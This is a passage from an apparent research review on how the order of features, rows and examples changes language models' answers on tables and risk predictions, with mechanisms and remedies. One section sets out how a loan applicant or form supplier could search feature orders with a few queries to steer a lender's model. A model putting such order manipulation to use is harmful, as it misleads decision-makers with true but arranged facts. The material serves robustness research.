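### Gemini-2.5 and GPT-4o

ATP needs a model's gradients, which companies do not provide for closed models. The tests on Gemini-2.5 and GPT-4o instead used random shuffles, reversals and an evolutionary search, which keeps the most harmful orders from each round and recombines them. The evolutionary search needed 30 queries per question.

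| Dataset | Model | Original | Rows reversed | Columns reversed | Random shuffle | Evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WTQ | Gemini-2.5 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| WTQ | GPT-4o | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| TATQA | Gemini-2.5 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| TATQA | GPT-4o | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| FeTaQA | Gemini-2.5 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
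| FeTaQA | GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

These models answered nearly all questions well in the original order, so their performance can't have dropped because the task was too hard.

The last column probably overstates the effect of order. The team reports no control that repeats the same order, and a search that keeps the worst of 30 answers will also pick up bad answers caused by variation between runs. Atil and colleagues found that GPT-4o's answers can vary a lot even when the prompt is identical. ATP is less affected because it chooses an order by its loss, before the model writes an answer.

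However, run-to-run variation should not lower an average score after a single shuffle, so the fall from 0.96 to 0.68 for GPT-4o on TATQA needs another explanation. The fall is also much larger than earlier results suggest. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, lost 2 points on single-cell questions from the same dataset when they shuffled the rows and 6 when they shuffled the columns. Dong and colleagues shuffled rows and columns together and included harder questions that combine several cells, which may explain some of the difference. The size of the effect in closed models will remain uncertain until someone repeats the test with the same questions and a same-order control.

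Zhou and colleagues also shuffled the columns in another dataset, WikiSQL. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by only 2.2 points, but 19 per cent of its answers changed between right and wrong. About 11 per cent became wrong and 8 per cent became right.

### A failure that looks unfinished

The paper prints one failure in full. The task was to find which competition in a table of Australian sports attendance had the largest average per match. The correct answer is the State of Origin series, with 62,202. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave this answer in a few sentences when the table was in its original order. ATP then shuffled the rows and swapped the last two columns. With the new order, the model started to copy out the table, left out two competitions, misspelled others, and ended with "The maximum value in average Match attendance is 62".

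The judge scored the answer "62" at 0.1, which is fair because it does not name a competition. But "62" looks like the beginning of 62,202, so the model may have found the right row and stopped early. The team also measured less attention to the correct row after the reordering, though only in this example. They do not report how many of the other failures were incomplete answers. A model that only has to answer "yes" or "no", or whose risk estimate comes from token probabilities, could not fail by stopping partway through a number.

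Predicting one patient's risk differs from these tests in two other ways. The model can find or calculate the answers to the test questions from the table, but to estimate risk it has to weigh all the features of one record. The tables also name each feature only once, in the header, so the model has to work out which name belongs to a value several lines below. A record written as "The creatinine is 1.6 mg/dL" keeps the name beside the value. Xing and colleagues found that JSON, which also repeats the names, helped the two models they tested that do not reason before answering.

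Another limitation is that the open models tested are small and date from 2025 or earlier, and the closed ones are several generations behind those of late 2026. Xing and colleagues found that order still affected GPT-5 in 2025, but they used random shuffles. Nobody has published a comparable search on the strongest current models.

### Worst cases with and without an adversary

Most users have no adversary choosing an order to cause errors. A hospital that exports every record in the same layout needs to know how that layout performs compared with other reasonable ones. ATP does not measure this, because it picks a different order for every question. Qwen2.5-14B's score of 0.26 on WTQ therefore combines results from many layouts, and any one of them, if fixed, may be bad for some cases and good for others.

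The worst case can be far from ordinary use. In an invented example, a patient has ten features, and the predicted risk averages 0.10 across all orders, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The decision threshold is 0.20, five standard deviations above the average. If the risks follow a normal distribution, a random order has about a one in 3.5 million chance of pushing the risk over the threshold. Ten features have about 3.6 million possible orders, so about one of them should do so. A perfect search would find that order and correctly report that the patient's decision can flip, but this is almost irrelevant to a hospital that uses one arbitrary order.

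A search is more useful to a hospital when it finds no order that changes the decision than when it finds one. If the search was thorough, finding none is stronger evidence of stability than a few random shuffles could give. It is still not proof, because the search may have missed the worst order. Developers can also train models on any harmful orders the search finds.

The worst case matters directly when someone who benefits from a wrong prediction controls the order. A loan applicant might choose how to order their details in a document that a lender's model reads, or a software supplier might design the form that sets the order for every applicant. Every fact would be true, so checking the facts would not reveal the manipulation. *PEARL* describes the same threat for labelled examples, where a user changes only the order of the examples.

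Someone who wanted to exploit order sensitivity would need to try different orders on the model, and the software would have to pass the chosen order on unchanged. They would not need the model's weights, since the evolutionary search needed only 30 queries. That search used the correct answers to judge which orders were harmful, but someone who wants a particular decision doesn't need them. An applicant, for example, can keep the order that gives the lowest predicted risk of default. A supplier has to use one layout for everyone, but could still choose the one that produces the most approvals or refusals overall.

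## Why language models respond to order

Order affects a language model's predictions partly because of the model's architecture and partly because the model learned from ordinary text, where word order carries meaning. Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks built around an operation called attention. Attention in its simplest form ignores order, but designers add mechanisms that make it sensitive to order.

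### Attention as a weighted sum

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers and updates these lists in a series of layers. In each layer, attention brings information from other tokens into a token's representation. The model computes a score s_j for how relevant token j is to the token it is updating, and a value v_j, which is the information that token j can pass on. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to one and takes the weighted sum of the values:

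a_j = e^(s_j) / Σ e^(s_k)

output = Σ a_j v_j

Suppose that the last token of a prompt attends to one token each for age, creatinine and haemoglobin, with scores of 1, 2 and 0, which give weights of 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09. Listing the three tokens in another order changes neither the weights nor the weighted sum. The output is one sum divided by another, so it fits the form that Zaheer and colleagues proved for all permutation-invariant functions on sets.

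A model that used only this operation would be invariant to order, but it could not tell which value in a record belongs to which name. The texts "age 67, creatinine 1.6" and "age 1.6, creatinine 67" contain the same tokens and differ only in token order. Transformers get position information from a causal mask and usually also from a position encoding. This information makes the order of whole features matter too.

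### The causal mask and two features

A language model learns by predicting each token of a text from the tokens before it. The causal mask sets the attention weight of every later token to zero, so the model cannot copy the token it is predicting.

If age comes before creatinine in a record, the model's representation of creatinine can reflect the patient's age. This is useful because the same creatinine level suggests weaker kidneys in an older person. If creatinine comes first, its representation can't reflect age, although the representation of age can reflect creatinine. The final token, from which the model predicts its answer, has access to both features in either order.

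A toy calculation shows why the order still matters. Suppose the token for age is the number 1, the token for creatinine is 2 and the final token is 0. Each layer adds to every token's number the average of that number and all the numbers before it.

| | Age first | Creatinine first |
|---|---|---|
| Age after one layer | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| Creatinine after one layer | 3.50 | 4.00 |
| Final token after one layer | 1.00 | 1.00 |
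| Final token after two layers | 3.17 | 3.50 |

After one layer, the final token's value is the same in both orders because it has averaged the same three numbers. In the second layer, it averages representations that already depend on the order. The result includes 1.28 times the first feature's number and 0.94 times the second's. The first feature counts for more because it reaches the final token both directly and through the second feature.

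Real models have dozens of layers and learn their attention weights, so they can learn to compensate. A model's representations can depend on order without making its answer wrong, as Tao (2026) found in a study of 16 small models, *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*. Each problem listed rules such as F(3) = 7 and G(7) = −2 among irrelevant ones and asked for a result such as G(F(3)). Tao presented 100 problems in 50 orders and measured how clearly the models' internal representations separated the orders. The more accurate models separated them more clearly, with rank correlations of 0.62 to 0.86 in three versions of the task. In the version with the longest chains of rules, the correlation was no longer significant after accounting for model size. The study doesn't show that tracking the order helps models solve the problems.

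### Position encoding

Many models also include the distance between tokens in the attention scores. The simplest method, ALiBi, subtracts a penalty of m × distance from each score. Suppose m is 0.02 and two equally relevant features are 10 and 50 tokens before the final token. Their penalties are 0.2 and 1.0, so the nearer feature gets about 2.2 times the weight of the other (e^0.8). If the features swap places, the other one gets the larger weight.

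Llama and Qwen models instead use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates the vectors used to compute each attention score by an angle that grows with the token's position. The score then depends on the tokens' content and the distance between them.

### Early and late positions

Several recent theories explain how these parts combine in a deep model. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) shows that the causal mask favours early tokens more strongly with every layer, as in the toy calculation, and that distance-based encodings partly offset this. With attention alone, however, a very deep model would use only the first token, which doesn't happen in practice.

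Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, resolved the discrepancy by including residual connections, through which each layer adds to a token's representation instead of replacing it. These connections preserve information at its current position, which favours tokens near the end. The causal mask pushes influence towards the start, while residual connections and position encoding push it towards the end. The result is often a U-shape, with the least influence in the middle. Across 30 combinations of models and datasets, the average distance between predicted and measured influence was 0.09, compared with 0.62 when the theory left out residual connections.

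Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, found a U-shape even in models with random weights. For a model with H layers and no residual connections, a token's influence on the output is

(ln 1/x)^(H−1) / (H−1)!

where x is the token's position, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. With one layer, every position has the same influence. With two, a token a tenth of the way through the text has 3.3 times the influence of one halfway through, and with three layers it has 11 times as much. Residual connections add a sharp peak at the very last token. An untrained Qwen2 model with 24 layers followed the predicted shape closely, and removing RoPE made almost no difference.

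That last finding does not contradict Herasimchyk and colleagues, who studied trained models. Before training, attention scores are random, and rotating random numbers leaves them random. The peak in the untrained model can't by itself explain extra attention to the last feature or the last example, because the last token of a prompt normally belongs to the question or is a formatting marker. Chowdhury measured how strongly the output responds to small changes in each token, rather than accuracy, and does not claim that training can't overcome the bias.

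### Lost in the middle

Models' accuracy also follows the U-shape. Nelson Liu and colleagues named the effect in *Lost in the Middle* (2024), in which GPT-3.5 answered questions using a set of documents. The model's accuracy could fall by more than 20 points when the document with the answer was in the middle of the prompt.

The effect is much smaller in newer models. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, placed the relevant document at five positions among 20. In English, the gap between the best and worst position was 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. A gap of 2 points is about ten of the 500 questions, so chance could explain much of it. DeepSeek-V4's gap was larger in Arabic, at 6.2 points.

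The U-shape can also disappear when a prompt approaches the maximum length a model can handle. According to *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025), the advantage of early positions then fades, and accuracy is higher for information near the end. A single patient's record is far too short for this to happen, but a prompt with thousands of past patients might be long enough.

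### What training adds

How a model uses position depends on its training as well as its architecture. Clinical notes usually begin with the patient's age and sex, as in "a 67-year-old man with diabetes", and give test results later. A model trained on many such notes has had more training in interpreting creatinine when the age comes first. A record that starts with haemoglobin and ends with age is less familiar, so the model may handle it less well. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because companies rarely publish their training data.

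Fine-tuning can create a stronger dependence on order, which would explain NCPL's large errors on reordered records. If creatinine is the third feature in every training record, the model can fit the data equally well by relating the outcome to the value labelled "creatinine" or to the third number.

Training also makes models more sensitive to boundaries in text. Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from different documents without separators. The trained Qwen2 model responded especially strongly to tokens at the joins, while the untrained one did not. The U-shape also recurred on a smaller scale between joins. Each labelled example in a prompt is likewise a segment between boundaries, so the same process might produce a U-shape within every example, though Chowdhury did not test tables.

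### False neighbours

Serialization turns a table into a single line of text, which places items side by side even when their adjacency has no meaning. In the string "creatinine:1.6 haemoglobin:11.2", the value 1.6 sits between its own name and the name of the next feature. Moving creatinine changes what follows 1.6. When a prompt contains several rows, the end of one row is also next to the start of the following row.

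In the table of Australian sports attendance from the permutation search, for example, every row originally ended with a year. After the search swapped the last two columns, every row ended with an average attendance, so the correct figure of 62,202 came directly before "Super Rugby", the name of the next competition.

In *The Power of Order*, Dong and colleagues measured the attention from the first token of each row to the last token of the previous row. This attention rose from 0.017 to 0.026 after the reordering, while attention within rows fell slightly, from 0.0093 to 0.0086. The result fits the idea that false neighbours misled the model, but it comes from a single table, which the team chose because the model failed on it.

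In *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026), shuffling the statements in a logic problem changed the accuracy of four models, and improved it for one type of problem. The suggested reason is that having related statements next to each other had led the models to settle too early on a wrong interpretation.

### Where trained models direct their attention

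Liu and colleagues examined attention in Llama-3-8B on their ten-feature task. For each number the model predicted, they added up the attention from the number's tokens to each example in the prompt, to each feature's name across the examples, and to each feature's value across the examples. All three sets of totals formed a U-shape, with more attention on the first and last examples, and on the first and last features within them, than on those in the middle. The totals would have been roughly equal if the model had used all examples and features alike. The differences were statistically significant, and the pattern was similar with 20 other examples.

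The team then shuffled the features so that X4 came first and X7 last. Attention still followed a U-shape across the positions, so these two features received more of it than before. If the extra attention had depended on how useful the features were, it should have moved with them.

The attention measurements in the sports table are harder to interpret. Dong and colleagues measured the attention from the tokens of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answer to the two cells that it needed:

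| Cell | Original order | After reordering |
|---|---|---|
| State of Origin series | 0.0149 | 0.0032 |
| 62,202 | 0.0082 | 0.0025 |

Attention to the name of the competition fell by a factor of 4.6, and attention to the number by a factor of 3.3. The researchers conclude that the new order directed the model to the wrong evidence. But with that order, the model also copied out most of the table instead of answering in a few sentences. Copying requires attention to one cell after another, which lowers the average for any single cell. The failed answer may therefore have caused the drop in attention, rather than resulted from it. Comparing attention at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, would avoid this problem.

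### Separating the mask from training

In *From Table to Cell*, Kwok, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared models with and without a causal mask while developing TABALIGN, a system for answering questions about tables. Two of the models were diffusion language models, which fill in missing tokens anywhere in a text and can attend in both directions.

The team used 1,600 tables in which people had checked which cells were relevant to a question. They calculated an AUC for how well each model's attention separated relevant cells from irrelevant ones. They then put the rows in five different orders and measured how much the AUC varied:

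| Model | Direction of attention | Mean AUC | Standard deviation across orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Left to right | 0.623 | 0.138 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Left to right | 0.628 | 0.123 |
| DiffuLLaMA-7B | Both, after conversion | 0.639 | 0.123 |
| LLaDA-8B | Both, from the start | 0.677 | 0.074 |
| ModernBERT | Both, from the start | 0.569 | 0.046 |

LLaDA's attention varied about 40 per cent less than Qwen3-VL's. DiffuLLaMA's developers took a left-to-right model and trained it further to attend in both directions, yet it was no more stable than Qwen3-VL. Removing the causal mask was apparently not enough to undo what the model had learned with it.

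The evidence is limited because the models also differ in training data and age, and because it comes from reordering rows, not features. ModernBERT's low variation may be partly due to its attention, which was only slightly better than chance at finding relevant cells. LLaDA can still distinguish positions, which may be why some of the variation remained.

### From attention to cause

A model multiplies each token's attention weight by the token's value, so a high weight alone doesn't show that the token affected the prediction. A token with a weight of 0.6 and a value of 0.1 contributes 0.06, while one with a weight of 0.2 and a value of 2 contributes 0.4. Herasimchyk and colleagues therefore account for the values in their analysis of RoPE models. Models also often give much of their attention to the first tokens of a text even when these carry no useful information, a pattern called an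 attention sink. Averaging over attention heads, the parallel attention operations within a layer, can hide further differences.

Liu and colleagues call their results descriptive evidence and a plausible explanation, which seems right because they did not show that predictions changed most in the cases where attention was most uneven. Llama-3-8B was also less sensitive to reversed examples than GPT-4o-mini, whose attention outsiders can't inspect.

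To establish cause, researchers have to change something inside the model and observe the effect on the prediction. With a technique called activation patching, they could run the model on both orders of the two-feature example, copy its representation of creatinine from the age-first run into the creatinine-first run, and check whether the predicted risk moves towards that of the age-first run. If it does, the representation of creatinine carries at least part of the order effect, but if the risk hardly changes, the cause lies elsewhere. They could also block attention from creatinine to age in the age-first run and see whether the gap between the two predictions shrinks.

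Writing the whole prompt twice lets every token in the second copy attend to everything in the first, and it can be used with any model. In the example, the second mention of creatinine has access to age in either order. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) tested this method in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* on seven commercial models without step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy improved significantly in 47 of 70 tests and never fell significantly. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length brought no improvement.

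Repetition helped more when the answer options came before the question. This is expected if the mask is the problem, because without repetition the model has to process the options before it has access to the question. In an extreme case, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite had to give the 25th name in a list of 50, with the question after the list. Repetition raised its accuracy from 21 to 97 per cent.

Repetition may also help in other ways, since three copies often did much better than two on the list tasks, even though two are enough to give every token access to every other. *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling* (2026) found a similar benefit from further copies when models labelled individual words, and suggests that each copy gives the model more processing for each token. Leviathan and colleagues measured accuracy rather than flip rates, so their experiment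 supports the view that the mask contributes to order sensitivity but doesn't show how much.

### Longer reasoning

If a model writes out its reasoning before answering, it can restate the relevant facts in a new order, and later tokens can attend to the restatement. Leviathan and colleagues note that reasoning models often begin by repeating parts of the request. When they asked models to think step by step, repeating the prompt significantly improved results in only 5 of 28 tests and significantly worsened them in one.

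This suggests that longer reasoning should reduce order effects, and on factual questions it often does. Li and colleagues put the correct answer to the same multiple-choice questions in each of four positions. The table shows the gap in accuracy between the best and worst position, in percentage points:

| Model | Direct answer | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 |
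| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

The gap shrank for four of these models, stayed the same for GPT-5.2 and grew for DeepSeek-V3.2. DeepSeek-V3.2 had a smaller gap in its thinking mode, in which it writes a much longer chain of reasoning. The researchers describe such models as nearly immune to position bias, but they tested this mode in only two models, both from DeepSeek. Larger models did not reliably avoid the bias either. GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points when it answered questions in Chinese step by step.

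The same team looked at 65 multi-document questions on which thinking mode did better. In about two thirds of them, the model had either compared conflicting documents or picked out a more relevant one.

Reasoning can reduce order sensitivity without eliminating it. *Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares accuracy when the image comes before the text in a prompt with accuracy when it comes after. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the gap between the two orders was 19.0 points on one benchmark and 6.1 on another. With the thinking version, the gaps were 7.2 and 5.0 points.

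The results are worse for choices that depend on preference. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested four small models and found a larger estimated position bias in all of them when they wrote out their reasoning. For Llama 3.1 8B the bias rose from 0.17 to 2.63, and for Qwen 3 8B it also changed direction. The paper suggests that the written reasoning may justify an initial leaning towards one position. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that reasoning models tended to favour the last option when judging which answer people would prefer, but were much less affected on factual questions. DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, showed a similar preference for the last option, so reasoning may not have caused it.

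Estimating a patient's risk partly resembles both kinds of task, since it starts from facts but requires a judgement. None of these experiments reordered the features of a record, so they don't show whether longer reasoning would make risk predictions more stable.

Order can affect how a model reaches an answer even when the answer stays the same. *Tampered ML* (2026) tested whether models could choose between an original machine learning study design and an altered version. In cases they got right in both orders, several models reasoned for longer and reported less confidence when the original came second. A predicted risk also expresses confidence, so feature order might shift it in a similar way.

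## Ways to reduce order sensitivity

Telling GPT-4o-mini to ignore the order did little to reduce its sensitivity. Researchers have had more success by controlling the order, combining predictions from several orders, or changing the model's training or design. Some of these methods work with any model, while others require access to the model's weights.

### Keeping to one order

The cheapest remedy is to sort the features before writing the prompt, for example alphabetically. Every arrangement of a record then leads to the same sorted record, so

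f(sort(πx)) = f(sort(x)) for every reordering π.

Using a fixed feature layout makes the system as a whole permutation invariant without increasing the compute needed for each prediction. It would also have prevented the large errors of NCPL, a predictor that Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned on records in a single layout. A hospital that moves such a model to a new records system can put the features back into the fine-tuning layout before each prediction.

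Sorting the attributes alphabetically leaves the model as sensitive to order as before. Suppose that a patient's predicted risk is 0.18 in alphabetical order and 0.23 in most other orders. With a threshold of 0.20, the hospital will never act, and repeating the prediction will never reveal that the decision depended on the order. Alphabetical order also depends on the attributes' names. In the invented patient's record, renaming "creatinine" to "serum creatinine" moves it from second place to fourth, so both the wording and the order of the prompt change.

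### Choosing an order on purpose

Developers could also search for an order that improves predictions. Lu and colleagues found that orders of labelled examples that worked well for one model often worked poorly for another, so developers would have to repeat the search for each new model.

Another approach is to derive the order from the data. *GOTabPFN* (Habib, Ahamed and colleagues, 2026) does this for tables with thousands of features and few records, which are common in genetics. It aims to place related features side by side, then divides the sequence into segments and compresses each into a single number. TabPFN then predicts from these numbers. The order matters because it determines which features the method merges.

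They tested the effect of the order on the Colon dataset, which has 62 samples and 2,000 features:

| Order of the features | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Chosen by the method | 88.2% |
| Random | 84.2% |
| Original | 81.7% |
| No reordering or compression | 86.9% |

The gap between the chosen order and a random one is two or three of the 62 samples, and accuracy varied by about ten points between repeated tests. TabPFN did almost as well without either step, so on this dataset the chosen order mainly avoided the damage from compressing unrelated features together. On seven other datasets of this type, the full method beat the best competing tabular foundation model by 0.1 to 4.2 points.

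Habib, Doretto and Adjeroh (2026), in *DynaTab*, propose a rule for when a chosen order should help:

P = 1 − n_intrinsic / n_total.

Here n_total is the number of features, and n_intrinsic is the number of dimensions needed to capture most of the variation in the data. If 40 dimensions capture most of the variation in 2,000 gene measurements, P is 0.98. If ten clinical features need eight dimensions, P is 0.20. P measures redundancy, although the researchers call it a success probability, because the formula includes nothing about the outcome or the model. By this measure, choosing the order carefully helps little when a record is short and its features are largely unrelated.

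### Averaging over several orders

Averaging the predictions from several random orders makes the result depend less on any one of them. Suppose that a patient's predicted risk has a standard deviation of s across orders. The sum of K predictions from independently drawn orders has a variance of Ks². Dividing the sum by K divides its variance by K², which leaves s²/K. The standard deviation of the average is therefore

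s / √K.

With s = 0.03 and K = 9, s / √K = 0.03 / 3 = 0.01. The hospital has to run nine prompts per patient to get this reduction, and it would need 36 to halve the result to 0.005.

The benefit of averaging predictions over several orders depends on how close the patient's mean risk is to the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.20 and the predicted risks are normally distributed. For a patient with a mean risk of 0.16, averaging over nine orders instead of using one reduces the chance that the prediction reaches the threshold from 9 per cent to about 1 in 30,000. For a patient with a mean risk of 0.19, the chance falls only from 37 to 16 per cent.

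Tabular foundation models commonly average their predictions over permutations of the input. The original TabPFN uses 32 permutations, and *TabPFN-MT* (Cureton and Armanfard, 2026) keeps this step in a version that predicts several outcomes at once. If the permutations act like independent draws, averaging over 32 of them reduces the standard deviation due to order to 18 per cent of its original value.

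In *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, Liu, Go and colleagues (2026) tested averaging as a way to reduce sensitivity to the order of answer options. (The ten-feature task is from a different team.) A decision model receives a question with a list of options and returns a probability for each option in a single step. Liu, Go and colleagues fine-tuned the small model Qwen3-1.7B to do this and compared eight remedies on seven datasets. They measured the accuracy drop, which is the average accuracy minus the share of questions the model answers correctly in every order tested.

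| Orders averaged | Average accuracy | Accuracy drop | 10.4 / √K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9% | 10.4 points | 10.4 |
| 2 | 68.3% | 7.0 points | 7.4 |
| 4 | 68.5% | 5.0 points | 5.2 |
| 8 | 68.7% | 3.5 points | 3.7 |

The formula applies to standard deviations, but the accuracy drop shrank at almost the same rate. If that rate held, reducing the drop to one point would take about 108 runs per question. Accuracy rose slightly because errors made with different attribute orders partly cancel out.

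On one of the datasets, using eight runs instead of one only slightly more than doubled the typical response time, because the graphics processor handled the runs in parallel. But the number of questions it could answer per second fell by four fifths.

Averaging predictions over many feature orders reduces variation, but the average can still be wrong. NCPL's error was higher in all eight new orders than in the layout used for fine-tuning, so an average over random orders would consist mostly of worse predictions. The same applies, to a lesser degree, if people arrange tables in ways that help a model interpret them, as Gardner and colleagues suggest. In such cases, predictions from one well-chosen order may be more accurate than the average over many.

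### Rotations and other shortcuts

Only an average over all n! orders is completely unaffected by feature order. The invented patient has five features and would need 120 runs, while a patient with ten would need about 3.6 million. A popular shortcut is to average over rotations, which are made by repeatedly moving the last feature to the front. Five features have five rotations, which together put each feature in each position exactly once.

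Rotating a record's features doesn't change the average prediction over all rotations, but shuffling them can. The 120 orders of five features form 24 groups of five rotations, and each group can have a different average. Rotations also keep most neighbouring features together. If haemoglobin comes right after creatinine in the first order, it does so in four of the five rotations.

In the decision model, rotations worked less well than random orders. On one dataset with 60 options, averaging over all 60 rotations left an accuracy drop of 3.9 points, while averaging over eight random orders left a drop of 2.8 points. Liu, Go and colleagues suggest that rotations preserve some of the bias because the options keep their relative order.

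A variant of this method is exactly invariant to the order of the options. It scores each option alone, shortlists the best, and averages the model's predictions over rotations of the shortlist. This takes 14 to 32 times as many tokens as a single run. The variant has no obvious counterpart for features, because a risk estimate should take account of the whole record rather than a shortlist of features.

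Another shortcut is to estimate how strongly a model favours each position and then correct for it. One method, PriDe, increased the average accuracy drop from 10.4 to 12.5 points, and another left it unchanged. Both apply the same correction to every question, so they can only remove a general preference for certain positions. The researchers conclude that most of the sensitivity is specific to each question. If the same is true of features, giving less weight to the first and last ones in every record would not solve the problem.

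### Training on shuffled features

Training without a fixed layout does not teach a model to rely on one. GReaT, a 2022 method for generating artificial table rows, shuffles the features in each training row so that the model can complete a row from any subset of features. PEARL changes the order of labelled examples instead, and it trains the language model on harmful orders rather than random ones. A small network proposes these orders and keeps searching for worse ones as the language model trains.

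Cai and colleagues train their tabular model, TabXLLM, on shuffled features using reinforcement learning, which reinforces a model's better answers. They put each training record in several orders, and the model writes several answers for each order. In classification, a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong answer in the right format earns 0.1, and anything else earns 0. Training then measures how many standard deviations each reward is above or below the average, both within its own order and across all orders.

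Suppose that the model writes four answers for each of two orders. Three are correct in order A and one in order B, and the wrong ones have the right format:

| Comparison | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Within order A | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| Within order B | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Across both orders | +1.00 | −1.00 |

If the two comparisons count equally, a correct answer scores 0.79 in order A and 1.37 in order B. Training therefore reinforces correct answers more strongly in order B, where the model rarely produces them, which should narrow the gap between the orders. When every answer in one order is wrong, the rewards within that order are identical, so only the comparison across orders provides a training signal.

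On 53 classification datasets that were not part of its training, the 8-billion-parameter TabXLLM model reached an accuracy of 70.2 per cent without examples, compared with 57.7 per cent for the ordinary Qwen3-8B. With 32 examples it reached 75.4 per cent, slightly more than the 74.0 per cent of CatBoost, a leading method based on decision trees. But TabXLLM was also trained extensively on tables, unlike Qwen3-8B, so shuffling can't explain all of its advantage over that model.

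These scores measure accuracy rather than stability. The reward depends only on whether each answer is correct, regardless of whether the answers in different orders agree. The paper's theorems concern the variance of the training signal, the chance of sampling a correct answer and the convergence of training. None of them guarantees that the trained model will give the same prediction in every order.

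A direct comparison of fixed and shuffled training exists for answer options. Liu, Go and colleagues trained their decision model on the same questions four times over, in one version with the options reshuffled each time and in another with the options always in the same order:

| Training | Average accuracy | Accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | 67.9% | 10.4 points |
| Four passes, reshuffled | 67.7% | 9.5 points |
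| Four passes, same order | 67.1% | 14.2 points |

Reshuffling made the accuracy drop a third smaller than equally long training without reshuffling. But repeating the same questions made the model more sensitive to order, which cancelled most of the benefit compared with a single pass. Repetition also lowered accuracy on three datasets unlike the training data, from 59.5 to 57.1 per cent with reshuffling.

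The experiment supports the explanation that NCPL failed because it learned from only one layout, but it also suggests that shuffling alone would not have made NCPL invariant. Developers would do better to shuffle a large set of records once than to show the model a small set repeatedly in new orders.

### Processing features as a set

Changes to the attention operation can guarantee invariance. McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues (2024), in *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning*, introduced a method called Set-Based Prompting, which removes both sources of order information from chosen parts of a prompt. If the features of a record are the chosen parts, it works as follows:

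1. The position numbers start again with each feature. If the text before the record has 20 tokens, the first token of every feature has position 21.
2. The mask blocks attention between features. A token in "The creatinine is 1.6 mg/dL" can attend to earlier tokens of that sentence and to the text before the record, but not to the patient's age.

The question after the record can still attend to every feature. In the earlier toy calculation with two features, the final token ended at 3.17 with age first and at 3.50 with creatinine first. With the new mask, in either order, age and creatinine have the values 2 and 4 after one layer, and the final token ends at 3.33. McIlroy-Young and colleagues prove that the order of the parts never changes the result, because neither the mask nor the position numbers depend on it, though rounding differences can remain.

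Despite its name, Set-Based Prompting requires access to the model's internal operations. It also lowers accuracy. The team suggests this is because the model does less computation, each part of the input has less information available, and the model has never encountered such input in training. In the patient's record, for example, the representation of creatinine can no longer reflect the patient's age, so the model has to combine the two later.

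The researchers tested Set-Based Prompting on multiple-choice questions with models from the GPT-2, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families. They left out the letters in front of the options because the letters would have reintroduced an order. On one set of questions, they also tested several models with all 24 orders of the four options. The Llama 2 models did at least as well with Set-Based Prompting as with a typical order, but Llama 3 did only as well as with its worst order.

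The results were better for labelled examples. The team gave the models four financial statements labelled by sentiment and asked for the sentiment of a fifth. Treating the four examples as a set often gave higher accuracy than running them in two orders and counting a case as correct if either order produced the right answer.

In another test, the models had to find a fact in one of ten documents. Dividing the documents into a few groups and removing the order only within each group tended to work better than removing it across all ten. Grouping keeps the input closer to what the model usually receives, but the order of the groups can still affect the answer.

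The team also found that changing only the mask reduced the variation between orders much more than changing only the position numbers, though the difference depended on the model. Because this experiment changed the model's internals, it is better evidence than attention measurements that the causal mask contributes to order effects.

*Set-LLM* (2025) first sets all position numbers to zero and lets the prompt's tokens attend to one another in both directions. These steps alone would make the model ignore the order of words as well as the order of items, so the method restores position numbers within each item and adds a mask that depends on which item a token belongs to.

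PINE, the method from *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (2024), lets items interact, which Set-Based Prompting prevents. Attention runs in both directions between documents but only from left to right within each one. PINE then assigns positions to the documents by their importance, computed from attention scores, so a document gets the same position wherever it was in the prompt.

### What invariance costs a trained model

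*Order Independence With Finetuning* (2025) attributes the loss of accuracy under Set-Based Prompting to a mismatch between training and use. The decision-model experiment allows a check, because Liu, Go and colleagues used nearly the same technique, under the name tree attention, both with and without training for it. The question forms the trunk, and each option is a separate branch. The table compares it with the other exactly invariant methods in their test:

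| Method | Average accuracy | Accuracy drop | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 67.9% | 10.4 points | 1× |
| Shortlist and rotations | 68.5% | 0 | 14–32× |
| Options processed without the question | 60.5% | 0 | 1× |
| Tree attention added after training | 66.8% | 0 | 1× |
| Tree attention used in training | 67.9% | 0 | 1× |

Adding tree attention to a finished model lowered its score by 1.1 points, but training the model with tree attention caused no drop on average. Each training step took about 20 per cent longer. The mismatch between training and use therefore explains the whole drop in this model, so the other two suggested causes can have contributed little.

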